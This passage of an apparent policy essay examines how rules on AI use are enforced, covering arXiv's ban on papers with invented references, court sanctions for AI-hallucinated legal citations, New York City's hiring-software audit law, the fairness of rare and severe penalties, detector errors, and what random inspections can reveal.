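The main criticism is that arXiv cannot enforce the ban at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed to an estimate that authors will post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer each appeal, and if they pursued only a few, the risk of punishment might be too low to change behaviour. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban because research integrity has many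 rules and few ways to enforce them. She expected it to work mainly against paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated papers.

There appears to be no public count of the bans. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026) summarised a *Nature* report that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May for invented references, but the summary gave no number.

Richardson's objection depends on how much the ban would hurt an author. Suppose that checking the references takes two hours, which the author values at $100, and that losing access to arXiv for a year would cost the author $5,000. Banning one offender in 50 would then make checking worthwhile. The loss could be much larger in computer science, where many researchers look for new work on arXiv first. With 3,000 offending papers a year, arXiv would have to complete about 60 cases, which seems feasible.

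Bans do little to deter paper mills, because when arXiv bans a mill's customers, the mill can sell its next paper under other customers' names. A rule that arXiv introduced in January 2026 may do more against mills. New authors now need an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough.

In October, arXiv added a limit that is much easier to enforce. Each author may submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. The submission system can count papers, so it catches nearly every breach without a moderator having to judge anything. Victor Galitski, a physicist at the University of Maryland, warned that co-authors could get around the cap by taking turns submitting.

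arXiv meant the cap to protect its moderators, about 300 volunteers who handle some 1,000 papers a day. Nearly 4,000 papers were waiting in October. Dietterich said that arXiv was testing language models for moderation but was far from using them. Submissions rose despite the cap, from 40,363 in September to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen more without it, but one month is too short to tell.

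Total submissions are a very weak measure of whether the ban deters careless authors. It would be better to compare the share of papers with invented references before and after May 2026. Researchers have already estimated that papers posted in 2025 on four such servers contained nearly 150,000 invented references, and they could repeat the estimate for 2026. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret, because authors can have software check their references without reading the rest of the paper any more carefully. Sigurðsson said that arXiv's own detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and authors react to the tools.

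### Court sanctions for invented citations

Courts have punished far more people than the conferences or arXiv have, under a rule that predates language models. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges sanction those who file claims without reasonable grounds. Language models sometimes invent cases that look real, and lawyers who don't look them up end up citing them.

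Rule 11 lets lawyers use AI to draft briefs. In the trademark case *Flycatcher*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote that her court did not oppose AI in legal research and writing, but had to act when a lawyer repeatedly refused to verify his citations. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), she would have found a violation even if she had accepted the lawyer's own account, because he had submitted cases without reading them.

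Invented cases are easy to prove once someone checks. Judges find some, and opposing lawyers often find them because they have to answer the argument and stand to gain if it collapses. Opposing lawyers also have a financial reason to look. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) explains that the largest awards come when opponents ask for the cost of contesting a filing with invented cases. This works like a whistleblower reward, except that the opponent has already received the evidence.

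Courts can penalise a lawyer for invented citations without establishing that she used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces an order against a New York lawyer who claimed to check every citation by hand and never explained where the invented ones came from. The magistrate counted a citation as invented only if nobody could locate the case by name or if it led to a wholly unrelated case. He left out typographical errors and real cases that she had badly mischaracterised. A manual check would have immediately exposed any citation that met this standard, so her account could not be true. He fined her $2,500.

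That is a typical amount. In April 2025, a New York magistrate wrote that sanctions usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In August, a Connecticut judge imposed a $3,500 penalty and referred the lawyer to the state bar, which can suspend a licence.

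The largest penalties are much higher. An Oregon lawyer had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* describes as a possible record. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 of the other side's costs.

#### What the rising count can show

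Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the AI use. It is not meant to track every fake citation. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. It held 1,352 by April 2026 and 1,870 by August 11, according to Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, a newsletter for litigators.

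This growth could occur even if sanctions work, although many commentators take it as a sign that they do not. The number of decisions depends on how many filings lawyers and litigants draft with AI, how often they leave an invented citation in, and how often somebody notices. Suppose that people file 10,000 AI-drafted documents in one year, that 5% contain an invented citation, and that courts catch half of these. That makes 250 decisions. The following year, they file 60,000 such documents, only 2% contain an invented citation, and courts, now more alert, catch 70%. That makes 840 decisions, more than three times as many, although the violation rate has fallen by 60%.

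The database's growth has also stopped accelerating. Charlotin told Bloomberg that he was adding two or three decisions a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. The database then grew by 1,158 decisions in the 225 days from the end of December to August 11, or about five a day. If lawyers' use of AI kept growing over those months, the share of AI-drafted filings with invented citations may have fallen.

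The plateau is weak evidence that sanctions work. AI tools may have become more accurate, and decisions come weeks or months after the filings they concern. The database relies partly on contributions from the public, and Charlotin said in December that keeping it up was "starting to feel a bit too much", so the plateau could partly reflect how many decisions he can process.

No study seems to have separated the effect of sanctions from these other changes, but one could use court orders on AI use in filings. Sugar counts 797 of them, issued by different courts at different times. Researchers could randomly sample filings from courts that had just issued an order and from courts that had not, then check every citation against a legal database. This would measure violations directly, including those that no judge noticed.

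#### Who the sanctions reach

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, up to October 2025, in which lawyers had submitted AI-tainted filings. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This may be partly because many American lawyers work in small firms, and big firms may also catch more errors before filing. Half of the cases in which the tool was named involved a version of ChatGPT.

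Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and one of them in four within 30 days. These repeats are weak evidence of whether a first sanction changes behaviour, because a lawyer may have filed the later documents before the first judge ruled. *Flycatcher* provides clearer evidence. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the lawyer's first brief did not exist. When the judge asked him to explain, his answer contained another false citation, and so did the reply brief he proposed while she was still considering the matter. She concluded that neither her orders nor the threat of sanctions had deterred him, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*.

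Repeat offenders are easy to notice in the database, but it doesn't include lawyers who started checking their citations after reading about a sanction. A $2,500 fine should be enough to persuade lawyers to check. If checking 20 citations takes a lawyer about three hours at $300 an hour, skipping the check saves $900, and the expected fine exceeds that saving if the chance of detection is above 36%. An opponent who reads the brief carefully might well catch a false citation that often. Lawyers who are caught also risk damage to their reputation and referral to the bar.

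Pfefferkorn notes that the lawyers caught often did not understand that the tools invent cases. People who don't know that they are breaking a rule cannot be deterred from it, though news of a sanction may teach them. Even knowing the risk does not always prevent misuse. In Illinois, a court imposed sanctions of $50,000 on a firm of roughly 440 lawyers and $10,000 on one of its partners. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the partner and several colleagues had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI, and that another court had already sanctioned her.

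People who represent themselves are harder to deter with penalties. They have no licence to lose, and many use a free chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, so a large fine would often go unpaid. The data that Pfefferkorn downloaded contained 160 American cases involving them and 114 involving lawyers.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits and notices to applicants, comes close to having no detection at all. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has been responsible for enforcing it since July 2023.

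Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure whether employers obeyed. They asked 155 students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In October and November 2023, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it may not have applied to most of them. It covers software only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law applies if an employer bases 40% of each hiring decision on a program's score and 30% each on an interview and a work sample. It no longer applies if the employer cuts the score's weight to 30%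 and raises the other two to 35% each. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and records no weights for anyone to inspect, and there is no formal procedure for challenging its decision.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. They emailed employers to ask, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City, a rare sign that the law had changed an employer's behavior.

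Employers have a strong reason to decide that they are exempt. A published audit can supply evidence to someone suing for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. American regulators commonly suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that line. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market fail it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that the audits published under the law come mostly from employers with favorable results.

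The department was poorly placed to find the rest because its enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that a program scored them, so the people who could complain are mostly those the employer has notified.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and few checks that the department started on its own. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

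*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), published by RiskTemplate, a company that sells compliance templates, reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed. The department had found one. Some of the 17 might not hold up in a hearing, but if all of them did, the department's review caught about one violation in 18, or under 6%. The inspections in the running example catch 80%. If they caught as few violations as New York's, the penalty needed to deter the employer would rise from $12.5 million to $180 million.

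California's law on dismissals gives employers similar leeway, since they can tell themselves they never rely "primarily" on software. But New York's law doesn't shift the burden of proof as California's does, and it gives applicants no right to sue under it.

### Comparing the four

| | What the rule forbids | Detection probability | Usual penalty | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, Policy A | Any use of a language model in reviewing | Over 80% for pasted reviews, near zero for reworded ones | Rejection of the referee's own paper | Very clear |
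| arXiv | Posting AI output without checking it | Unknown; probably high for leftover chatbot remarks | One-year ban | Clear for invented references, less so for other errors |
| Courts | Filing citations without checking them | Unknown; higher when an opponent reads closely | $1,000 to $5,000, sometimes far more | Clear for invented cases |
| Local Law 144 | Using covered software without a published audit and notice | Very low | Fines from $500 | Employers decide whether it applies |

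Policy A is the only one of these rules that bans delegation itself, and it also bans much harmless help. Like a duty of human review, Policy B reserves only the judgement for a person, but ICML did not try to enforce Policy B. arXiv and the courts let people delegate the writing as long as they check the result. Local Law 144 punishes only unaudited or undisclosed use.

The four examples differ far more in how likely violations are to be detected than in how much the penalties would probably deter someone who calculates whether to break the rule. Where a violation leaves evidence in a document that someone else reads, as with a pasted review or an invented case, modest penalties seem large enough to outweigh the hours saved. New York's employers keep the evidence to themselves, and higher fines would not change that. None of the four examples tests very rare inspections combined with an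 enormous penalty.

An enforcer of California's law could borrow a method from the courts and check the written reason for a dismissal against the personnel file. An inspector could then find references to a warning that nobody gave or a meeting that never took place, without asking who wrote the reason. But a manager could correct such errors, or have software correct them, and still give the case no thought.

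As AI improves and invents fewer cases and references, courts and arXiv will find fewer violations, but false citations will also do less harm. In peer review, however, a model that writes a careful review with no odd phrases still replaces the referee, and ICML would have no way to detect it.

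## Unequal and arbitrary enforcement

Critics may call rare, severe enforcement unfair for any of four reasons. One violator may pay a penalty while equally guilty rivals pay nothing. Inspectors may target one group more than another. The same fine may close one firm and barely affect another. Officials may also use a heavy penalty against their opponents, or impose it on someone who did nothing wrong. A measure that addresses one of these complaints can make another worse.

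### Equal guilt and unequal punishment

If 1,000 employers in the running example delegate dismissals despite the threat, then in a year about 16 of them pay $12.5 million each and the other 984 pay nothing. The total is the same as if all 1,000 had paid $200,000 each. The two arrangements are equivalent in Becker's calculation, but many people would not see them that way.

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis started from a puzzle in criminal law. Two people shoot at their enemies with equal malice. One kills his target and is executed for murder, while the other misses and gets a short prison sentence, although only luck separates them. Lewis suggested that the law in effect sentences both to a lottery, which the offender loses if the victim dies. He then asked whether an open lottery, in which convicts drew straws on the gallows steps,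 would be just.

Lewis set out the case as a dialogue. The defender of the lottery says that equally guilty convicts get equal treatment because they face the same odds. The critic replies that some die and some go free, and that the court left their fate to chance. The defender answers that people already accept lotteries as fair when a burden is hard to divide, and that these convicts knew the risk when they committed the crime. Lewis thought the defender was winning the argument but justice was somehow on the critic's side. He concluded that such lotteries are probably unjust and admitted that he did not understand why.

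According to notes from a philosophy course at Pomona College, a student suggested that a lottery might be a legitimate way to allot punishment if a society lacks the resources to punish every offender.

Random inspection is easier to defend than Lewis's lottery in one respect. Lewis's court lets some offenders go after finding them guilty, whereas an inspector who visits 200 employers penalises everyone she catches and does not know who the other violators are. The defence still depends on violators facing equal odds, and often they do not. Lewis distinguished a game of chance from a game of skill, in which an offender counts on his own cleverness or his lawyer's. An employer that stages its reviews might face a 0.4% chance of detection while one that is worse at hiding violations faces 1.6%, so employers that hide violations badly would receive most of the penalties.

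A discount for violators who confess partly answers the complaint that enforcement is arbitrary. If any violator can come forward and pay just under $200,000, those who end up paying $12.5 million knowingly took that risk, except for employers that never realised they were breaking the law.

Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Fairness of Sanctions*, worked out what happens to the cheapest enforcement policy when the public dislikes disproportionate penalties. They write v(F) for the value that onlookers place on seeing a violator pay a fine F, which can be negative. A violation that brings its author a gain g and does harm h then adds to social welfare, on average,

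g − h + p·v(F) + (1 − p)·v(0).

The last two terms cover the cases in which the violator pays the fine and those in which he escapes it. They add a loss each time someone pays a huge fine, and without them the best fine would be everything the violator owns.

In one numerical example, the harm is $1,000, violators' gains are spread evenly from zero to $2,000, and nobody can pay more than $10,000. Onlookers think $1,500 is the right fine, and their displeasure grows with the square of the distance from it. A $10,000 fine counts as a loss of $7,225, and a violator who escapes counts as a loss of $225. If fairness is ignored, the best policy is a $10,000 fine with an 8% chance of detection. If fairness is included, the best fine falls to $3,827, the chance of detection rises to 17%, and the cost of enforcement more than doubles. The average penalty drops from $800 to $651, so the share of people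 who commit the violation rises from 60% to about 67%.

Fairer fines can require more inspection, but a smaller fine also makes each inspection deter less, and Polinsky and Shavell show that the best detection probability can therefore fall. The size of each effect depends on how much people care about proportionate punishment. The figures in the example are invented.

In the running example, a penalty of $1.25 million would need a 16% chance of detection, which means 2,000 inspections a year instead of 200, at a cost of $10 million instead of $1 million. If the heavier penalty deterred everyone and inspectors made no mistakes, nobody would ever pay it, and the extra $9 million would do very little to make enforcement fairer. The case for spending it depends on the violators whom the threat fails to deter and the employers whom inspectors wrongly accuse.

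### Who gets inspected

When inspections are rare, inspectors must choose whom to inspect, and the best evidence of bias in that choice comes from American tax audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million tax returns, mainly for 2014, and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhood. Because errors in these estimates can distort a comparison, they measured the gap in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. They checked this approach on North Carolina records in which people had stated their own race.

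The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the credit but faced 43% of the audits of those claims, according to Fortune (2024).

Elzayn and colleagues sorted claimants by how much tax they had underreported and found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level, so larger errors by Black claimants do not explain the disparity. Racist auditors are also an unlikely cause, because software selects most of these audits and does not use race as an input.

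To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which had revealed the errors on each return. They treated the claimants in this sample as the whole population and simulated selecting returns for audit under different rules. The table shows what share of each group would be audited under each rule, with the overall audit rate set to the IRS's own.

| Rule for choosing returns | Black claimants | Other claimants |
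|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap in audits reverses when the selection rule targets all unpaid tax instead of wrongly claimed credits. The IRS's main selection program targeted those credits, most of which involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Black claimants made that mistake more often, at 27% against 16% for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues think one reason may be a tax rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest sums of unpaid tax, however, came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

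The choice of target explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the actual gap was wider than selection by true credit overclaims would produce. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the prediction software widened it, since the birth records the software used more often lacked the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

Cost helps explain why an agency might prefer the narrower target. Auditing a claimant with little or no business income cost the IRS about $23, while auditing one with a substantial business cost about $370. The more expensive audits would still pay for themselves, because the extra tax they uncover exceeds their extra cost. An agency enforcing California's dismissal law could develop the same preference. If its software ranked employers by how quickly an inspector could close the case, it would send inspectors to small shops with no lawyer and poor paperwork,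 whether or not those shops delegated more than others.

After an early version of the research appeared in January 2023, the IRS told the Senate Finance Committee that September that it would substantially reduce postal audits of such credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of choosing cases. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), confirmed the reduction. But the IRS had no results yet from the new methods, and TIGTA found that it had set no measurable goals for closing the gap.

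Fewer audits shrink the gap in audit rates, measured in percentage points, even if the software selects returns the same way. The number of audits may keep falling, now because of staff losses. The IRS lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026, and new audits of individuals fell by 30% in a year, according to CFO Brew.

### The same fine for unequal firms

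A $1 million penalty would take everything from an employer worth $1 million but only a thousandth of a year's revenue from one with annual sales of $1 billion. Finland avoids this problem for individuals with day fines. A court or the police set the number of days according to the offence, and the offender's income determines the amount per day. In 2023, the businessman Anders Wiklöf had to pay €121,000 for driving 32 kilometres an hour over the speed limit.

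Finnish drivers respond only modestly to income-based speeding fines. Martti Kaila's *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* found that drivers did not keep their speed just below the point where these fines begin, although crossing it can cost a well-paid driver a great deal. A €200 larger fine reduced repeat offences by about 15% over the next six months, and the effect then faded. Many drivers probably did not know the fine schedule until they were fined.

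European laws such as the AI Act scale fines for companies by capping them at a share of worldwide turnover. This suits deterrence if the gain from breaking a rule also grows with the size of the firm. Suppose delegating dismissals to AI saves any employer 0.05% of its turnover, which is $200,000 for a firm with a turnover of $400 million. A penalty of 3% of turnover would then deter employers of every size if the chance of detection were above about 1.7%. A single fixed fine would be too small to deter the largest firms or more than the smallest could pay.

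Turnover is a crude measure of how large a fine a firm can afford. A fine of 3% of turnover would take a year and a half's profit from a supermarket chain with $1 billion in sales and a 2% profit margin, but only about five weeks' profit from a software company with the same sales and a 30% margin.

A fine that is trivial for those who pay it can be worse than no fine. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Over the following weeks, late arrivals roughly doubled. They stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine three months later.

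Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. They may also have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. The experiment covered only ten centres and one very small fine, so it is not evidence that a large fine would backfire. Still, a manager who once felt obliged to read a worker's file might similarly come to see California's $500 penalty as the price of not reading it, and the law does not set a higher civil penalty for employers who do this all year.

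### Opponents and the wrongly accused

If a rule is vague and most people break it occasionally, an official can almost always find a violation by someone she dislikes. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned prosecutors that their most dangerous power was to choose a person first and then search the law books for an offence. Because California's law leaves "primarily" undefined, an official there would have plenty of employers to choose from, and the threat of a $12.5 million penalty would give her a great deal of power over each of them.

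Political pressure seems to affect who gets inspected. In *The Political Economy of the IRS* (2001), Marilyn Young, Michael Reksulak and William Shughart found that the IRS audited a smaller share of returns in states that mattered to the president's re-election and in states whose representatives sat on the committees that oversaw it. In 2013, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported that the IRS had singled out applications for tax-exempt status for extra scrutiny if the group's name included terms such as "Tea Party". A later report found that the IRS had also used terms associated with the left. Staff may have been looking for a quick way to sort applications, but the groups could not tell that from outside.

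American courts rarely help people who suspect such treatment. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who allege racial bias must show that prosecutors spared similar people of another race before they can demand the government's records. Someone caught by a scheme that finds one violator in sixty would struggle to identify the other fifty-nine.

In *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, a TechRadar opinion article, the head of a software company defends discretion, arguing that human enforcers can overlook trivial violations and give warnings, and that automated enforcement of every rule would end this leniency. The argument is strongest where the law forbids things that many people do harmlessly. It is weaker where a single case can bankrupt a firm, because an official can be lenient with one firm and not another.

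#### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that try to detect machine-written text make mistakes, and when they are used to enforce limits on AI use, those mistakes can lead directly to punishment. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Like language models, people writing in a second language tend to use common words in predictable orders.

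Some detectors have improved since. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) compared several on about 2,000 human-written passages and machine-written versions of them. Only one, the commercial program Pangram, kept false accusations below 0.5% while catching nearly all the machine text. But Ahmad Pratama (2025) tested three popular tools on scholarly abstracts and found that they made disproportionately many errors on work by non-native speakers and in certain disciplines.

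Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations, and the share that are false rises as more people obey the rule. Suppose that students hand in 50,000 essays, that machines wrote 5% of them, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 2,250 guilty students and 475 innocent ones, so about one accusation in six is false. If the threat of punishment then works and only 1% of the essays are machine-written, it flags 450 guilty students and 495 innocent ones, so more than half of the accusations are false.

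Universities have already had trouble enforcing AI rules fairly. The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and dismissed roughly a quarter of the cases after investigation, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires people to write the papers in its position paper track, which publishes arguments instead of experiments, and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. In 2026 the track's chairs relied on Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and reports the share that look machine-written. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions without appeal and asked for proof that people had written another 123.

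To avoid wrongly flagging papers, the chairs used passages of about 100 words, which made Pangram less likely to flag a paper for a few sentences of AI text. They also ran it on 159 papers that another conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none reached a score of 50%. But a sample of this size cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 2%, which would mean as many as 18 wrongly flagged papers among the 969 submissions. The true number should be smaller because the chairs used stricter thresholds for most rejections.

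The chairs have weaker evidence that Pangram can tell permitted editing from forbidden writing. They had a language model edit or rewrite passages from ten human-written papers, and Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted changes. Zero errors in ten passages is consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. If an author has the same program polish every paragraph, Pangram could also make the same error throughout the paper. The chairs counted AI translation as borderline, which matters most to people who draft in another language, but they reported no separate error rate for authors writing in a second language.

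The rules for rejection also treated some honest authors badly. The chairs rejected a paper without appeal if it scored 90%, or 80% if the author had certain other marks against them. The threshold fell to 50% if the authors had declared that they used no AI or had left the declaration blank, and the chairs rejected 22 papers on this ground. A high score does suggest that a denial is false, but an author who wrote every word unaided would also deny using AI, and would then face rejection at a lower score than an author who admitted some use.

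Authors who could appeal had to supply an online version of the paper showing its history before and after the use of AI, but the policy they had agreed to included no instruction to keep one. ICML avoided most of these difficulties by using hidden phrases that a human reviewer would almost never write by chance.

### Whether unfairness lowers compliance

Unfair enforcement is objectionable even if everyone keeps obeying, and it also weakens the scheme if it makes people less willing to obey. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case that unfairness reduces compliance in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts followed fair procedures were more likely to see them as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. In judging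 the authorities, people gave more weight to whether they had been heard and treated with respect than to whether they had won.

These were correlations between survey answers, and law-abiding people may have more pleasant dealings with the police. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research and concluded that it had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law.

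Experiments have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police at half of the roadside checks for random breath tests followed a script in which they explained that they had chosen the driver at random, asked for the driver's views and thanked the driver. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) found that these drivers thought better of the police. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) repeated the experiment in Scotland, where drivers who heard the script trusted the officers less. Both trials measured opinions, so they don't show whether drivers later drove drunk less often.

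The best evidence of an effect on behaviour is a trial in three American cities by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022). Crime was 14% lower in high-crime streets where officers had received intensive training in fair treatment than in similar streets with ordinary patrols. But residents' views of police legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups of streets, so the training may have worked in some other way.

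In a laboratory experiment for *Fiscal Inequity and Tax Evasion* (1980), Michael Spicer and Lee Becker taxed all subjects at the same rate but told some that they paid more than others and some that they paid less. Those who believed they paid more evaded the most, and those who believed they paid less evaded the least.

In Becker's model, punishing more innocent people weakens deterrence as much as an equal fall in detection does, but researchers disagree about whether people respond equally to both. Matteo Rizzolli and Luca Stanca (2012) let subjects steal from one another under different error rates, and found that wrongful punishment encouraged theft more than wrongful acquittal did. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2016) found that both errors reduced cooperation equally in a game about contributing to a common fund, although subjects preferred letting a guilty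 person escape to punishing an innocent one.

There is less evidence on the effects of biased selection. The IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, said that the audits of Black taxpayers "degrade trust in our tax system", according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. That is plausible, but it does not show that anyone paid less tax as a result. Elzayn and colleagues point to a different harm. Audits typically freeze a low-income family's refund, and earlier research suggests that they can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

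Harsh penalties may also discourage people from reporting violations. Polinsky and Shavell argue that people are more willing to help the authorities when the punishment seems fair. Employees might not report their firm if they expected the penalty to close it and put their colleagues out of work. If each of the ten insiders in the running example had a 1% chance a year of reporting instead of 3%, the penalty needed would rise from about $730,000 to about $1.8 million.

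### What the remedies cost

A public lottery, like Brazil's for municipal audits, stops officials from choosing whom to inspect. It does not equalise the chance of detection, since some violators hide better than others. It also finds fewer serious violations than letting officials choose, as the Gujarat experiment showed. A compromise is to give suspicious employers more tickets in the draw and everyone else at least one. Officials then have to write down in advance what earns an extra ticket, so an outsider can check whether the criteria fall mainly on one group.

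Publishing inspection rates by size of firm, industry and region would let people notice patterns like the racial disparity in tax audits years sooner. The enforcer has to collect the relevant facts, though. The IRS does not record race, so outsiders had to estimate it. But if small firms learn that their inspection rate is 0.5%, they may conclude that they can safely ignore the rule.

A higher standard of proof protects the innocent but lets more violators go. Suppose a stricter standard cuts wrongful findings from one in ten inspections of compliant employers to one in a thousand, but also cuts the chance that inspecting a violator leads to a penalty from 80% to 50%. If all 10,000 employers complied and 200 were inspected each year, the number wrongly penalised would fall from 20 a year to one every five years. Keeping the same expected penalty for violators would take 320 inspections a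 year, at an extra annual cost of $600,000. That seems small next to 20 mistaken penalties of $12.5 million each.

An enforcer that punishes few people can afford to offer appeals. If inspectors caught 16 violators a year and all of them appealed, at a public cost of $50,000 each, the appeals would cost $800,000 a year. But NeurIPS offered appeals only to authors against whom the evidence was weaker. Appeals also favour firms with lawyers, unless the enforcer pays a small employer's legal costs when the employer wins.

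Graduated penalties, which start low and rise with each violation, are gentler on people who made one mistake. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many communities that successfully shared water or pasture. Times Higher Education reports that some scholars thought a one-year ban from arXiv too harsh for a first offence. But a low first penalty deters little when inspections are rare. If the employer in the running example paid $200,000 when first caught and $12.5 million after that, it would expect to lose only $3,200 a year until its first conviction, which would take more than 60 years on average. Graduated penalties work where inspectors come often enough that they are likely to catch a second offence.

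## Whether rare inspections can hold an agreement together

Inspections and penalties deter people who are tempted to cheat. They can also reassure people who would rather comply as long as their rivals do. Becker's model covers only deterrence, because his offender compares a gain with an expected penalty and ignores what others do. An agreement among competitors also depends on assurance, meaning each member's confidence that the others are complying.

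Suppose that 1,000 employers have agreed not to let AI decide dismissals. Fifty of them delegate anyway, whatever the others do. The other 950 will comply unless they believe that more than 8% of members are cheating. If they know that the true figure is 5%, the agreement holds. If they believe a rumour that it is 15%, all 950 start to delegate, although the gain, the penalty and the odds of inspection have not changed. A penalty that deterred everyone would prevent this, but only if each employer believed it also deterred its rivals, including firms too poor to pay it.

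### What a random sample can show

Random inspections can measure how common cheating is even when they are too rare to deter it. Suppose inspectors pick 50 of the 1,000 members at random. The table's columns show the chance that they find at least one cheat if an inspection detects cheating every time, 80% of the time (as in the running example), or one time in 18 (roughly the rate that auditors' findings implied for New York City's hiring law).

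| Members who cheat | Always detected | Detected 80% of the time | Detected one time in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 3% |
| 50 | 93% | 88% | 13% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% | 24% |

A member who cheats alone has a 95% chance of not being drawn for inspection, but if a hundred members cheat, at least one of them will almost certainly be drawn. If inspectors never miss a violation and find that all 50 members they inspect are complying, an outsider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of members cheat.

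The strength of this evidence depends on the number of inspections and hardly at all on the size of the group. In the running example, 200 clean inspections would show with the same confidence that fewer than 2% of the 10,000 employers were violating the law. The result would be about the same with a million employers, and it doesn't depend on whether the penalty is $500 or $12.5 million.

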